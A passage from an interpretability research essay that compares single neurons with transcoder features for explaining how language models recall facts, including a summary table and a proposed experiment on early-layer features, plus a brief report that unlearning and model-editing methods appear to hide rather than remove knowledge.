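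Shone and Dunlap also traced how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to that fact. This fits the *ADAG* result, where "Austin" stayed in first place without the "Dallas Texas" group. It also changes how we can interpret Google DeepMind's failure to read the athlete lookup, because a fact spread over many neurons can still be readable as long as each neuron contributes something recognisable.

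Neurons that write related concepts such as "basketball", "Chicago" and "NBA" would show which attributes the model retrieved, but explaining the lookup also requires showing how the model recognised the name.

Neurons may also help test whether a model has lost a fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. ROME and MEMIT edits also seem to hide a subject's original attributes rather than remove them.

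### Which parts of recall need a dictionary

The table separates results on factual prompts from results that bear on facts only by inference.

| Step | Results for neurons on factual prompts | Results on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a name | Single neurons give access to facts about many popular subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, less reliably in other models | Transcoder features represent two-word phrases much better than neurons do |
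| Looking up an attribute | Google DeepMind could not explain how Pythia's neurons turn a name into a sport | Few early transcoder features match a neuron |
| Representing a bridge entity | Llama has a group for Dallas and Texas, but Gemma's neuron graph lacks one for Vermont | None that tests this directly |
| Promoting an answer | Llama has neurons for capitals and for "John" | Neuron features often supply over half of the activations in late layers |

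Neurons look most useful for the last step. If a transcoder's "say a capital" features mostly copy neurons, it adds little there, although it may still separate the uses of a neuron that has several. The case for a dictionary is stronger for names and attribute lookups. For instance, transcoders often find units like the layer 1 feature for "Michael Jordan", which are rare among neurons.

That case depends on early features being real units of the model, which the stability tests don't establish. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their repeated transcoders on layer 22 of a 34-layer model, well after the layers where a model would first recognise a name. A direct test would train several transcoders on the early layers from different random starts, then trace prompts about the same athletes through each. If the features for a player and a sport recurred without matching single neurons, and removing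 them had the same effect each time, the dictionary would be finding part of the lookup that individual neurons don't show.
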